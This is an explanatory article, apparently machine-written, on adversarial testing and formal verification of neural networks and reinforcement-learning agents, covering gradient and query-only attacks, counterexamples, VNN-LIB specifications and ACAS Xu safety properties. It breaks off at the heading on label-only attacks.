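# Adversarial Testing of Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning Agents: Disproving Claims of Trustworthiness

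## What an attack can disprove

Adversarial testing means deliberately searching for inputs or situations that make a machine-learning system fail. Researchers first applied it to image classifiers, in work that grew rapidly after 2013, and then to agents that learn by trial and error. Its counterpart is formal verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that no such failure exists. Both can be used to check claims of trustworthiness, such as that a classifier is robust to small changes in an image or that a controller is safe within some range of conditions. Such a claim covers every allowed case, so a single allowed case in which the system fails, called a counterexample, refutes it.

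### Networks, agents and averages

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each category, and its label is the category with the highest score. The network computes its output in layers. Each node in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. ReLU, a very common activation function, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero.

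*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, three nodes in each hidden layer and all biases zero. For the input (0, 1), the first set of weights yields the sums 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The second set then yields 3, −2 and 8, which become 3, 0 and 8. Large networks do the same kind of calculation with millions of weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these weights by adjusting them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on example data. Which nodes ReLU sets to zero depends on the input, so the network follows different linear rules in different regions of the input space, which makes its overall behaviour hard to work out from the weights.

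A reinforcement learning agent makes a series of decisions. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, perhaps a camera image, which may show only part of that state. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the return of an episode as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Unlike a classifier's mistake, an agent's mistake changes the state it faces next, so errors can build on each other.

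Accuracy and expected return are both averages. DeepMind (2019) pointed out that the usual practice of training on one set of data and testing on another reveals average-case performance but not worst-case performance. For example, if a normal episode returns 100 and a crash returns 0, an agent that crashes once in a thousand episodes still averages 99.9. Better training towards the same goal does not necessarily help. Jiang, Liu and Kong studied safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises reward subject to safety constraints, and showed that even the optimal policies are vulnerable when someone perturbs their observations.

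### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the assumption that a classifier with good test results would also behave well on images very close to each test image. This had seemed natural, since a tiny change to a picture of a car leaves it a picture of a car. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network assign l to x + r, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. Solving that exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the label l, and tuned the weighting until the network assigned l.

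The attack worked on every network and every sample tested. Two of the networks, both small ones for handwritten digits, had test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%. Tailored distortions averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced both networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise of a larger size, 0.1, caused no errors in either network. Even with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, about half were still classified correctly. On AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, changes too small to notice made a set of unrelated pictures all come out as "ostrich".

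Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the name "adversarial examples" while helping to write that paper. The authors had no firm explanation for how a network could generalise so well yet fail on inputs very close to practically every image. They suggested that these inputs are extremely improbable but dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, and said they did not know how often they occur.

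A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation and an attack that needed much less computation. It argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. For example, if a weighted sum over the 784 pixels of a digit image has weights all of size 0.5, and every pixel moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 784 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 3.92. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the sum typically changes by 0.14, which is 28 times less. This gap grows with the number of pixels, which is why a directed search can immediately find adversarial examples that random noise so rarely does.

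Their fast gradient sign method applies the idea to a whole network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising its value increases or decreases the loss, and then changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. With ε at 0.25, a visible change that still leaves the digits easy to read, a network with under 1% test error misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On the much larger GoogLeNet, a step of 0.007, the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label of a photograph. Training on attacked images cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but a claim that the network withstands all such changes is still false.

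The finding still holds for newer networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports it for most networks with the architecture long standard in image recognition.

### One failure against any number of passes

A claim of trustworthiness has the form "for every input in the allowed set, the system behaves correctly". A single confirmed example of incorrect behavior on an allowed input disproves it. Passing a million tests establishes the claim only for those million inputs, and the allowed set is usually much larger.

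*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. This is the reasoning behind Dijkstra's often-quoted remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. An image classifier has far more possible inputs than the multiplier. If each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit can only stay the same or move up or down by one fixed step, that one image already has about 10³⁷⁴ variants.

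A system must be correct on every possible input, even though it will meet only a handful, because nobody knows beforehand which ones. Dijkstra made this argument about a multiplier, which will perform a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its lifetime.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists exceptions to Dijkstra's slogan. When a program has few possible inputs, testing them all proves it correct. Testers can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that the program is right for a whole class if it is right for one member, and then test one member of each. But that proof requires looking inside the system, which is what Dijkstra recommended.

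### Testing, attack and verification compared

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes ordinary testing as running the system under several conditions and watching what it does. An attacker also runs the system repeatedly, but uses each result to guide the next run towards a failure. A verifier is a program that analyzes a whole region of inputs at once.

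| Activity | If a failure turns up | If none turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | The universal claim is false | The system works on the cases tried; if they were a random sample, there is also an estimate of how often it fails on similar ones |
| Attack | The universal claim is false | This search, with this budget, found nothing |
| Verification | The universal claim is false, provided the failing input really fails when run | Either a proof that the claim holds in the region, or no answer |

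The last two rows coincide for a linear classifier, which makes the difference between them easiest to see. Such a classifier computes a single weighted sum and chooses the label by whether the sum is positive or negative. Let the margin be this sum, with its sign flipped if the right label is the negative one, so that the margin is positive only when the classifier is right. If each input value may change by at most ε, the worst possible change lowers the margin by exactly ε times the total of the absolute weights. If the margin is still positive after subtracting this amount, this proves that no allowed change can cause an error. Otherwise, the worst change is a counterexample. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this worst-case change to a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99%.

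No such shortcut exists for a deep network. An attacker may find a low margin, but the true minimum may be lower. A verifier computes a lower bound on that minimum. The claim is false if the attacker finds a margin of zero or less, and true if the verifier's bound is positive. If the attacker finds only positive margins and the verifier's bound is not positive, the claim is undecided, and settling it takes a lot of computation. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes the problem as NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as networks grow.

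People sometimes report a failed search for counterexamples as a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an entrant, SobolBox, that samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs with optimisers, and reports that the property holds if none of those extremes violates it. Its developer labels these answers high-confidence but unsound. A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when a counterexample exists, but SobolBox may, because its search can miss the true extreme. In the competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to prove it by supplying an input that violated the property when the organisers ran it. This rule is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once.

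Proof also has weaknesses. According to the essay on Dijkstra's slogan, provers raise false alarms where tests do not, and a little testing may expose a real bug while a little verification achieves almost nothing. A proof also shows only that the system conforms to its specification, and people write bad specifications.

### Enemies, accidents and frequency

Goodfellow prefers to define an adversarial example as an input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a ...". Many failures involve no attacker, such as those caused by a drifting sensor or unusual light. Wu and colleagues likewise distinguish the uncertainty of a changing environment from malicious interference, and expect an agent to cope with both.

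A single allowed input on which the system fails disproves a universal claim, whether an adversary chose the input or it arose by chance, and a proof over the allowed set rules out both kinds of failure. The distinction matters when estimating how often the system fails. At comparable sizes of distortion, the two digit networks of 2013 failed on none of the randomly disturbed images and on all of the attacked ones. The result on attacked images matters to an operator with opponents, but an operator worried only about that kind of noise needs the failure rate on randomly disturbed images, which an attack cannot supply because it searches for failures regardless of how probable they are. One counterexample therefore does not refute a claim such as "fails at most once in a million hours". Testing a claim about a rate requires a probability distribution over situations and a way of counting.

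### Who attacks and who proves

Some of the same people do both, including Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In 2017 he and colleagues published ZOO, an attack that needs only the scores a classifier returns. On his homepage, *Huan Zhang (UIUC)*, Zhang calls it the first attack in the black-box, query-based setting. The page *adversarial learning*, from the group of his doctoral adviser Cho-Jui Hsieh, describes it more narrowly as the first optimisation-based attack that uses scores. The narrower claim is safer because the paper's title includes the phrase "without Training Substitute Models", which implies that earlier attacks trained them.

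Zhang's later work on agents includes a 2020 framework for perturbed observations and a 2021 method for learning the most damaging perturbations. At about the same time, a University of Maryland group worked on optimal attacks on agents and won a workshop prize for it, according to the university's *UMD Team Wins Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2021 Workshop* (2021). For proofs, Zhang's team develops the verifier α,β-CROWN. It won the verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Huan Zhang*, and won again in 2026. Work on proofs and work on attacks also help each other. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues built a stronger attack from branch and bound, the verifier's method of splitting a hard problem into easier ones.

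### The order of work

To test a trustworthiness claim, the tester first specifies which inputs are allowed and what counts as failure, then chooses a search method that suits the available access. A tester with the model's weights can use a gradient attack, while one who can only query the model needs a method like ZOO. Testing an agent calls for a search over whole episodes.

Any failure an attack finds needs to be confirmed on the system itself, along with a check that the input lies in the allowed set. Agate, another entrant in the 2026 competition, submitted invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out.

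If good searches repeatedly fail to find a counterexample, the next step is to attempt a proof. Several verification tools follow this order automatically. SuperSimple, which a researcher at RWTH Aachen wrote as a deliberately minimal baseline, first runs a gradient attack, then tries to bound the network's outputs tightly enough for a proof, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds.

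## Stating the claim so that one input can refute it

No experiment can contradict the bare word "trustworthy", because it specifies neither the inputs nor the failure. A testable claim needs a region C, which contains the allowed inputs, and a margin h, which is positive exactly when the network's output is acceptable. The claim is then:

for every x in C, h(x) > 0

Any x in C with h(x) ≤ 0 refutes the claim. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, write such claims in the form "if the input meets a precondition, then the output meets a postcondition." The precondition defines C, and the postcondition determines h.

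### Robustness as an inequality

Let s(x, j) be the score that a classifier gives image x for label j. For a test image x₀ with correct label y, C contains every image whose pixels all lie within ε of the pixels of x₀ and stay between 0 and 1. The margin is the score of the right label minus the highest wrong score:

h(x) = s(x, y) − max s(x, j), over all labels j other than y

If the correct label scores 5.1 and the runner-up 4.8, the margin is 0.3, and an attacker needs a change to the input within ε that reduces the margin to zero.

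Definitions of robustness differ on what counts as the right label. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the paper on an early verifier of that name, defines a network as locally robust at x₀ if it gives every point within a distance δ the same label it gives x₀. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit throughout that region passes this test but fails one that compares its output with the true label.

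Both definitions cover only inputs near one image. For a claim about all inputs, Katz and colleagues compare scores: for any two inputs within δ of each other, each score may differ by at most a fixed amount. Requiring nearby inputs to share a label would fail for any network that uses more than one label, because inputs on either side of the boundary between two labels can be arbitrarily close. Checking the score condition takes two copies of the network side by side, and Katz and colleagues managed to prove it only for small networks.

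### A network with two inputs

A very small example can be settled by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], there are two hidden ReLU nodes, and the output is the margin

m = c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where c is a constant. The claim is that m is positive everywhere in the square.

If x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, the two ReLU terms add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the total is that term alone, which is also at most 2. The lowest value of m is therefore c − 2, reached whenever x₁ = 1. The claim is true for c = 2.5, where the lowest margin is 0.5, but false for c = 1.99, where it is −0.01. In the second case, the point (1, 0) is a counterexample, since 1.99 − 1 − 1 = −0.01. The counterexamples form a thin strip along one edge of the square, covering about 0.25% of its area, so random sampling finds one about once in 400 tries.

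### Safety rules for an aircraft system

Claims about controllers often have no reference image to start from. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises on horizontal turns. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used.

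Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters. To cover the inputs between the tested points as well, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and tried to prove or refute each. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching, in which case the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The region C is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
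- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost directly opposite
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second, and intruder speed of at least 960

The margin is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores. It is positive exactly when another advisory has a lower score and is therefore selected. The property held on all 42 networks to which it applied.

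Property 8 applied to only one network, and that network violated it. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network gave a different advisory, which also differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

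### A file that describes the counterexample

Verifiers read such claims from a file, usually in a language called VNN-LIB, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the de facto standard. The network itself is in a separate file. A VNN-LIB file contains the conditions for a counterexample rather than the claim. If some input meets all the conditions, the answer is "satisfiable" and the claim is false. If no input can, the answer is "unsatisfiable" and the claim is true. For the two-input network, a version 2.0 file would contain, after a line giving the version:

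```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output M real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= M[0] 0.0))
```

The first four assertions keep the input in the square, and the last requires a margin of zero or less. It is easy to write the desired property in the last line by mistake, using > instead of <=. The tool would then report a correctly handled input as a violation.

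Negating a claim also swaps "and" with "or". An input violates property 3 only if "clear of conflict" scores no higher than each of the four alternatives, which makes four conditions joined by "and". An input violates robustness in a ten-label classifier if any of the nine wrong labels scores at least as high as the correct one, so the file lists nine possibilities joined by "or".

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) criticizes version 1.0 for lacking a formal grammar, which led solvers to accept incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also assumed a single network with one input and one output. People who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into one file first, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

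Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query. To test the claim that raising an input never lowers the output, a query declares the same network twice and describes two inputs, the second at least as large as the first but with a lower output. A query can also pair a network with a retrained or compressed version of itself, or constrain values in hidden layers. Number types are now explicit. The word "real" in the example lets the solver treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the deployed network rounds its numbers. Roy and colleagues describe the arithmetic operations as unchanged from version 1.0, but Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things version 1.0 could not express. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a 2.0 version, but tools fell back on the older version when they encountered constructs they did not support.

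### Rewriting a rule so that ordinary attacks can search for violations

Most published attacks search for a small input change that alters a classifier's label, so they can't directly test a rule about steering angles. Shriver and colleagues leave the attack unchanged and add layers to the network so that breaking the rule changes the label.

Their example is DroNet, a network that steers a drone from greyscale camera images. It outputs a steering angle S and a probability of collision P. The rule is that whenever P is at most 0.1, S must lie between −5 and 5 degrees. The method first negates the rule: a violation has P ≤ 0.1 and either S < −5 or S > 5. That makes two cases, each with its own extended network. For the case S > 5, the added layers compute

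v = ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S)

Each term is zero when its condition for a violation holds, so v is zero only when both conditions hold. (To exclude S = 5 exactly, the method moves the constant by the smallest step the computer can represent.) With P = 0.05, v is 2 when S = 3, so the rule holds, and 0 when S = 6, so the drone has broken it. The extended network outputs "violation" when v is 0 and "no violation" otherwise, and the attack tries to change "no violation" to "violation". Another layer at the front converts the attack's inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, to the original network's input ranges.

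The number v is a margin for its case. *Property Reduction*, from the documentation of the related verification tool DNNV, describes a variant that drops the labels and requires one output to stay above 0. The units affect the search but not the claim. Here one degree of steering counts ten times as much as 0.1 of probability, so an attack that follows the gradient will tend to change the angle first.

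The method needs conditions written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Shriver and colleagues examined 17 existing benchmarks, and 16 fit this form. Two attacks that take repeated gradient steps found violations of all ten rules of this kind for DroNet, while the verifiers the researchers tried could not handle the network's structure. On 100 problems for a self-driving-car network in two sizes, the attacks together found 82 violations and the verifiers found 33. A tool that mutates inputs at random was the best attack on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but it found no violations on the driving networks, which have 30,000.

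Agate, Shriver's entry in the 2026 competition, uses a similar transformation but combines all the cases into a single model. This works because the smallest margin across the cases is zero exactly when at least one case contains a violation. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) extends the idea to rules about concepts, in which certain recognisable features are sufficient for a certain label. An attack then searches for an input on which the network breaks the rule, and the ordinary attack on a label is a special case.

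### One decision or a whole episode

Shriver and colleagues could not cover one benchmark, a claim about how adaptive cruise control behaves over time. Claims about agents often concern behavior over time, and they are easy to confuse with claims about a single decision.

A claim about a single decision might be that the policy chooses the same action for every observation within ε of a given one, which is the classifier's claim with actions in place of labels. For a claim about a whole episode, x is the starting state together with everything the attacker changes during the episode, and computing h requires running the agent and its environment to the end. If the claim is "no collision", h can be the smallest distance between the vehicles during the episode minus the distance at which they touch. If the claim is that the return exceeds R, h can be the return minus R.

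Neither kind of claim implies the other. An agent may pass an obstacle on the left when the image it receives is disturbed and on the right otherwise, so its action changes but it hits nothing. Another agent may choose the same action whatever the disturbance and crash because that action was wrong. The ACAS Xu properties concern single advisories, and Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advisories avoids collisions.

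Some single-step claims do imply a claim about whole episodes. In cersyve, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, one network combines a controller, the system's dynamics and a learned safety certificate. The claim is that every state in a bounded space that the certificate marks as safe satisfies the safety constraint, and that one step from such a state leads to another state marked as safe. If both parts are true, an episode that starts in a state marked as safe satisfies the constraint however long it lasts.

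When a violation depends on many steps, Shriver and colleagues suggest unrolling, which means chaining copies of the network, one for each time step. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) instead builds a network from a dataset and applies Shriver and colleagues' tool to it. A counterexample for this substitute network is only a candidate until the real system fails on it too.

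If the environment is random, one episode with a return of 40 refutes "the return is always above 50" but not "the expected return is above 50". A counterexample to the second claim is an attack strategy, which the tester has to run many times to estimate the average return.

### The terms of the test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a robustness claim needs a threat model that specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, they say, the claim is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. In practice, the tester has to settle four things before the search begins.

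The perturbation set defines what the attacker may change. For images, the change to each pixel is commonly limited to ε. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, it makes more sense to limit how many features change. The size of the change may not matter for some attacks. For example, an attacker who disguises malware can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage.

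Access determines which searches are possible. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes four levels:

| Access | What the tester has | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole network, including any defence | The gradient of the margin |
| Scores | The output probabilities for each query | How the scores move between queries |
| Labels | Only the predicted class for each query | Whether the label changed |
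| A similar model | Training data for a substitute, but no details of the target | Counterexamples for the substitute, tried on the target |

The first is white-box access and the others are usually called black-box, but usage varies. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls attacks that query the target grey-box and uses "black-box" only for those that rely on a substitute. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), grey-box means partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Writing down what the tester could see is safer than relying on these labels.

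An attacker's access to the model does not affect whether a universal claim is true, but it matters when the claim is about limited attackers. For example, a counterexample found using gradients does not refute the claim that nobody who sees only labels can find a failure within 10,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, because robustness against such an attacker implies robustness against weaker ones, but not the reverse. A defence may still keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if the owner can easily replace it and queries cannot reveal it.

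The query budget, time and computing power all limit how thoroughly the tester can search. In the two-input network with c = 1.99, 100 random queries fail to find a counterexample about 78% of the time, and 2,000 fail less than 1% of the time.

The last choice is the success criterion. For a classifier, it may be any wrong label or only a particular one. A malware filter's owner, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. For an agent, the criterion might be a collision or a return below some threshold.

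### Regions that make a disproof worthless

If the region is too large, no network could satisfy the claim. For example, if ε is 0.5 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image one label, so it must be wrong for every original with a different label. The disproof is valid, but it reveals nothing about that particular classifier. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that unconstrained attackers can typically get past any defence, and treats such attacks as sanity checks.

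A disproof can also be real and specific to the network but irrelevant to safety. ACAS Xu's property 2 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower, and requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory. Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 of the 36 networks the property was meant for. They are also easy to find without a verifier. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports that a sampling search needed about 100 samples or fewer on several networks. Yet Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

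Some regions contain inputs that could never occur. In a language benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the region is a box enclosing the numerical vectors that encode several rewordings of a sentence. The box also contains vectors between these, so a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence.

A region can also be too small. One indoor-robotics benchmark in the same competition covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, so a proof there does not cover a one-centimetre bump. In the two-input network with c = 1.99, shrinking both input ranges to [−0.99, 0.99] raises the lowest margin to 0.01 and makes the false claim true. Widening the region after the claim has been stated is unfair to the developer. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust up to a certain total distance. An attack that uses a different distance measure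 and exceeds that limit may be useful research, but it does not refute that claim.

When no particular ε is well justified, the tester can look for the smallest ε at which a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues did this for an ACAS Xu network by trying several values of ε at five arbitrary input points. At one point the smallest ε lay between 0.025 and 0.05, and at another no input within 0.1 changed the advisory. They concluded that each point needs its own acceptable threshold.

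## Searching with queries alone: black-box attacks on classifiers

A tester who cannot see a network's weights can still send it inputs and read the answers. The crudest method is to try inputs at random. In the two-input network with c = 1.99, where failures fill about 0.25% of the square, 100 random points all miss with probability 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 0.78. The tester needs about 1,200 points for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

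It works far better to let each answer guide the next query. Suppose the system returns the margin m, and the tester starts at (0.2, 0.1), where m is 1.59. Moving one input at a time by 0.01 takes four queries:

| Query | Margin |
|---|---|
| (0.21, 0.10) | 1.57 |
| (0.19, 0.10) | 1.61 |
| (0.20, 0.11) | 1.59 |
| (0.20, 0.09) | 1.59 |

The slope along x₁ is (1.57 − 1.61) / 0.02 = −2, and the slope along x₂ is 0, so the tester lowers the margin by raising x₁ to its limit. At (1, 0.1) the margin is 1.99 − 1.1 − 0.9 = −0.01, so this point is a counterexample.

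In the quarter of the square where x₁ is below −|x₂|, both ReLU nodes output zero and the margin is 1.99 everywhere, so four queries from a starting point there don't show which direction lowers it. Rounding can also hide the slope. If the system rounded the margin to one decimal place, all four answers above would be 1.6. With steps of 0.1, the rounded answers along x₁ would be 1.4 and 1.8, which again give a slope of −2. A system that returned only a label would give the same answer to every query at either step size, so attacking it requires a different kind of search.

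### Estimating slopes from scores

The name ZOO stands for zeroth order optimisation, which means minimising a function using only its values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, applied the four-query calculation to image classifiers that return a probability for every label. If F(x, j) is the probability of label j and y is the original label, the function to push down is

f(x) = max{log F(x, y) − max log F(x, j), −κ}, with the inner maximum over all labels j other than y

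This is the margin computed on logarithms, with a floor at −κ. Chen and colleagues normally set κ to 0, so the attack stops lowering the margin once the label has changed. They use logarithms because a well-trained network often gives one label nearly all the probability, which hides small changes in the others. The attack minimises the squared distance from the original image plus a weight times f(x), to find a small change that succeeds. For an attack towards a chosen label, f instead compares that label with the most probable other label.

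The slope for pixel value i comes from the symmetric difference

[f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ changes that value alone and h is 0.0001. That is two queries per value, which is cheap for two inputs and very expensive for a photograph. Inception-v3, a classifier for the 1,000-label ImageNet photograph collection, takes 268,203 input values, so one complete gradient costs 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

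ZOO uses coordinate descent, so it never computes a complete gradient. In each round it picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes and changes only those values. On large images it also searches a smaller space. It optimises a noise image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours (3,072 values) and enlarges it to the size of the photograph before adding it. A smaller space is quicker to search but may not contain a counterexample, so for hard cases ZOO starts small, moves to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128, and concentrates on the regions where the noise has already changed most.

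In 2017, ZOO produced a wrong label for every image tried from two collections of small pictures, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. It produced a label chosen in advance in 98.9% of cases on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10. On Inception-v3, it changed the label of 88.9% of 150 photographs within 1,500 rounds, or up to 384,000 queries per photograph. The white-box attack that ZOO imitates, by Carlini and Wagner, succeeded on all 150 with about a third of the distortion. As a deliberately hard test, Chen and colleagues tried to make the classifier label a photograph of a bagel as a grand piano, a label with an initial probability of 0.0006%. ZOO first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without gradually enlarging the noise image, it had still not succeeded after 20,000 rounds.

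Most of that cost comes from measuring pixels separately. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, moved all the pixels at once in random directions u₁, …, uₙ, and estimated the gradient of the target label's probability P as

(1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where σ sets the size of the trial steps. Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction, and the sum weights each direction by its slope. In the two-input network, the single direction (1, 1) with steps of 0.01 returns margins of 1.57 and 1.61 from the same starting point, a slope of −2. The estimate is therefore (−2, −2), which is wrong about x₂. Following it anyway leads to (1, 1), where the margin is −0.01. Adding the direction (1, −1) and averaging would correct the estimate to (−2, 0), but the attack did not need it.

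After each gradient estimate, the attack moves every pixel a fixed amount in the indicated direction and clips the result to stay within ε of the original. It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images against Inception-v3, with ε set to 0.05 and a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each image. The median attack took 11,550 queries, which Ilyas and colleagues report is two to three orders of magnitude fewer than earlier gradient-estimation methods needed.

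They also attacked systems that return less information. If a system returns only the top label and its score, the attacker can't see the target label's score at the original image, so the attack has to start from a photograph of the target class. It then alternates between shrinking the allowed distance from the original, while keeping the target label on top, and raising the target's score with estimated gradients. This succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. If the system returns no scores at all, the attack adds random noise to its current image many times and measures the share of noisy copies that keep the target label. It uses that share as a substitute for the score. This worked on 90% of 100 images but took a median of 2.7 million queries. Clarifai's commercial classifier charged $2.40 per thousand queries at the time, after the first 2,500, so an attack using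 that many queries would have cost about $6,500 there.

### Random search without slopes

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradient. It proposes random changes and keeps each one only if it lowers the margin, using one query per proposal. The method is efficient because of how it chooses its proposals.

The attack starts by dividing the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and shifting each colour in each stripe up or down by the full ε. In each later step, it picks a square at a random position and shifts each colour inside it by the full ε, choosing up or down at random for each colour. Nearly every pixel therefore stays at the edge of what the perturbation set allows. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, and later squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

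Searching only the extremes can make counterexamples much easier to find. Of the four corners of the two-input square, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are counterexamples, so a random corner succeeds half the time, compared with once in 400 for a random point. That network's margin must reach its minimum at a corner because it is a constant minus a sum of convex functions. A deep network's margin may reach its minimum elsewhere, and Andriushchenko and colleagues rely on the observation that successful attacks usually end up at the extremes.

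The squares work well against networks built from convolutional filters, which combine small patches of neighbouring pixels. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, squares took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for changing the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. With ε at 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the full method failed on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or a third network, VGG-16. The median number of queries on VGG-16 was one, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

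Query-only attacks are useful even to a tester who has the weights, because they can find failures that gradient attacks miss. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that had been trained to resist small changes to every pixel. They limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) to 2.5. A repeated-gradient attack with full access and 100 restarts left the classifier 36.0% accurate, while one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries left it 2.4% accurate. The network's gradients were uninformative even though failures lay close by. This is called gradient masking, and it is why standard test suites for defences run Square Attack alongside gradient attacks.

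### Attacks that see only labels

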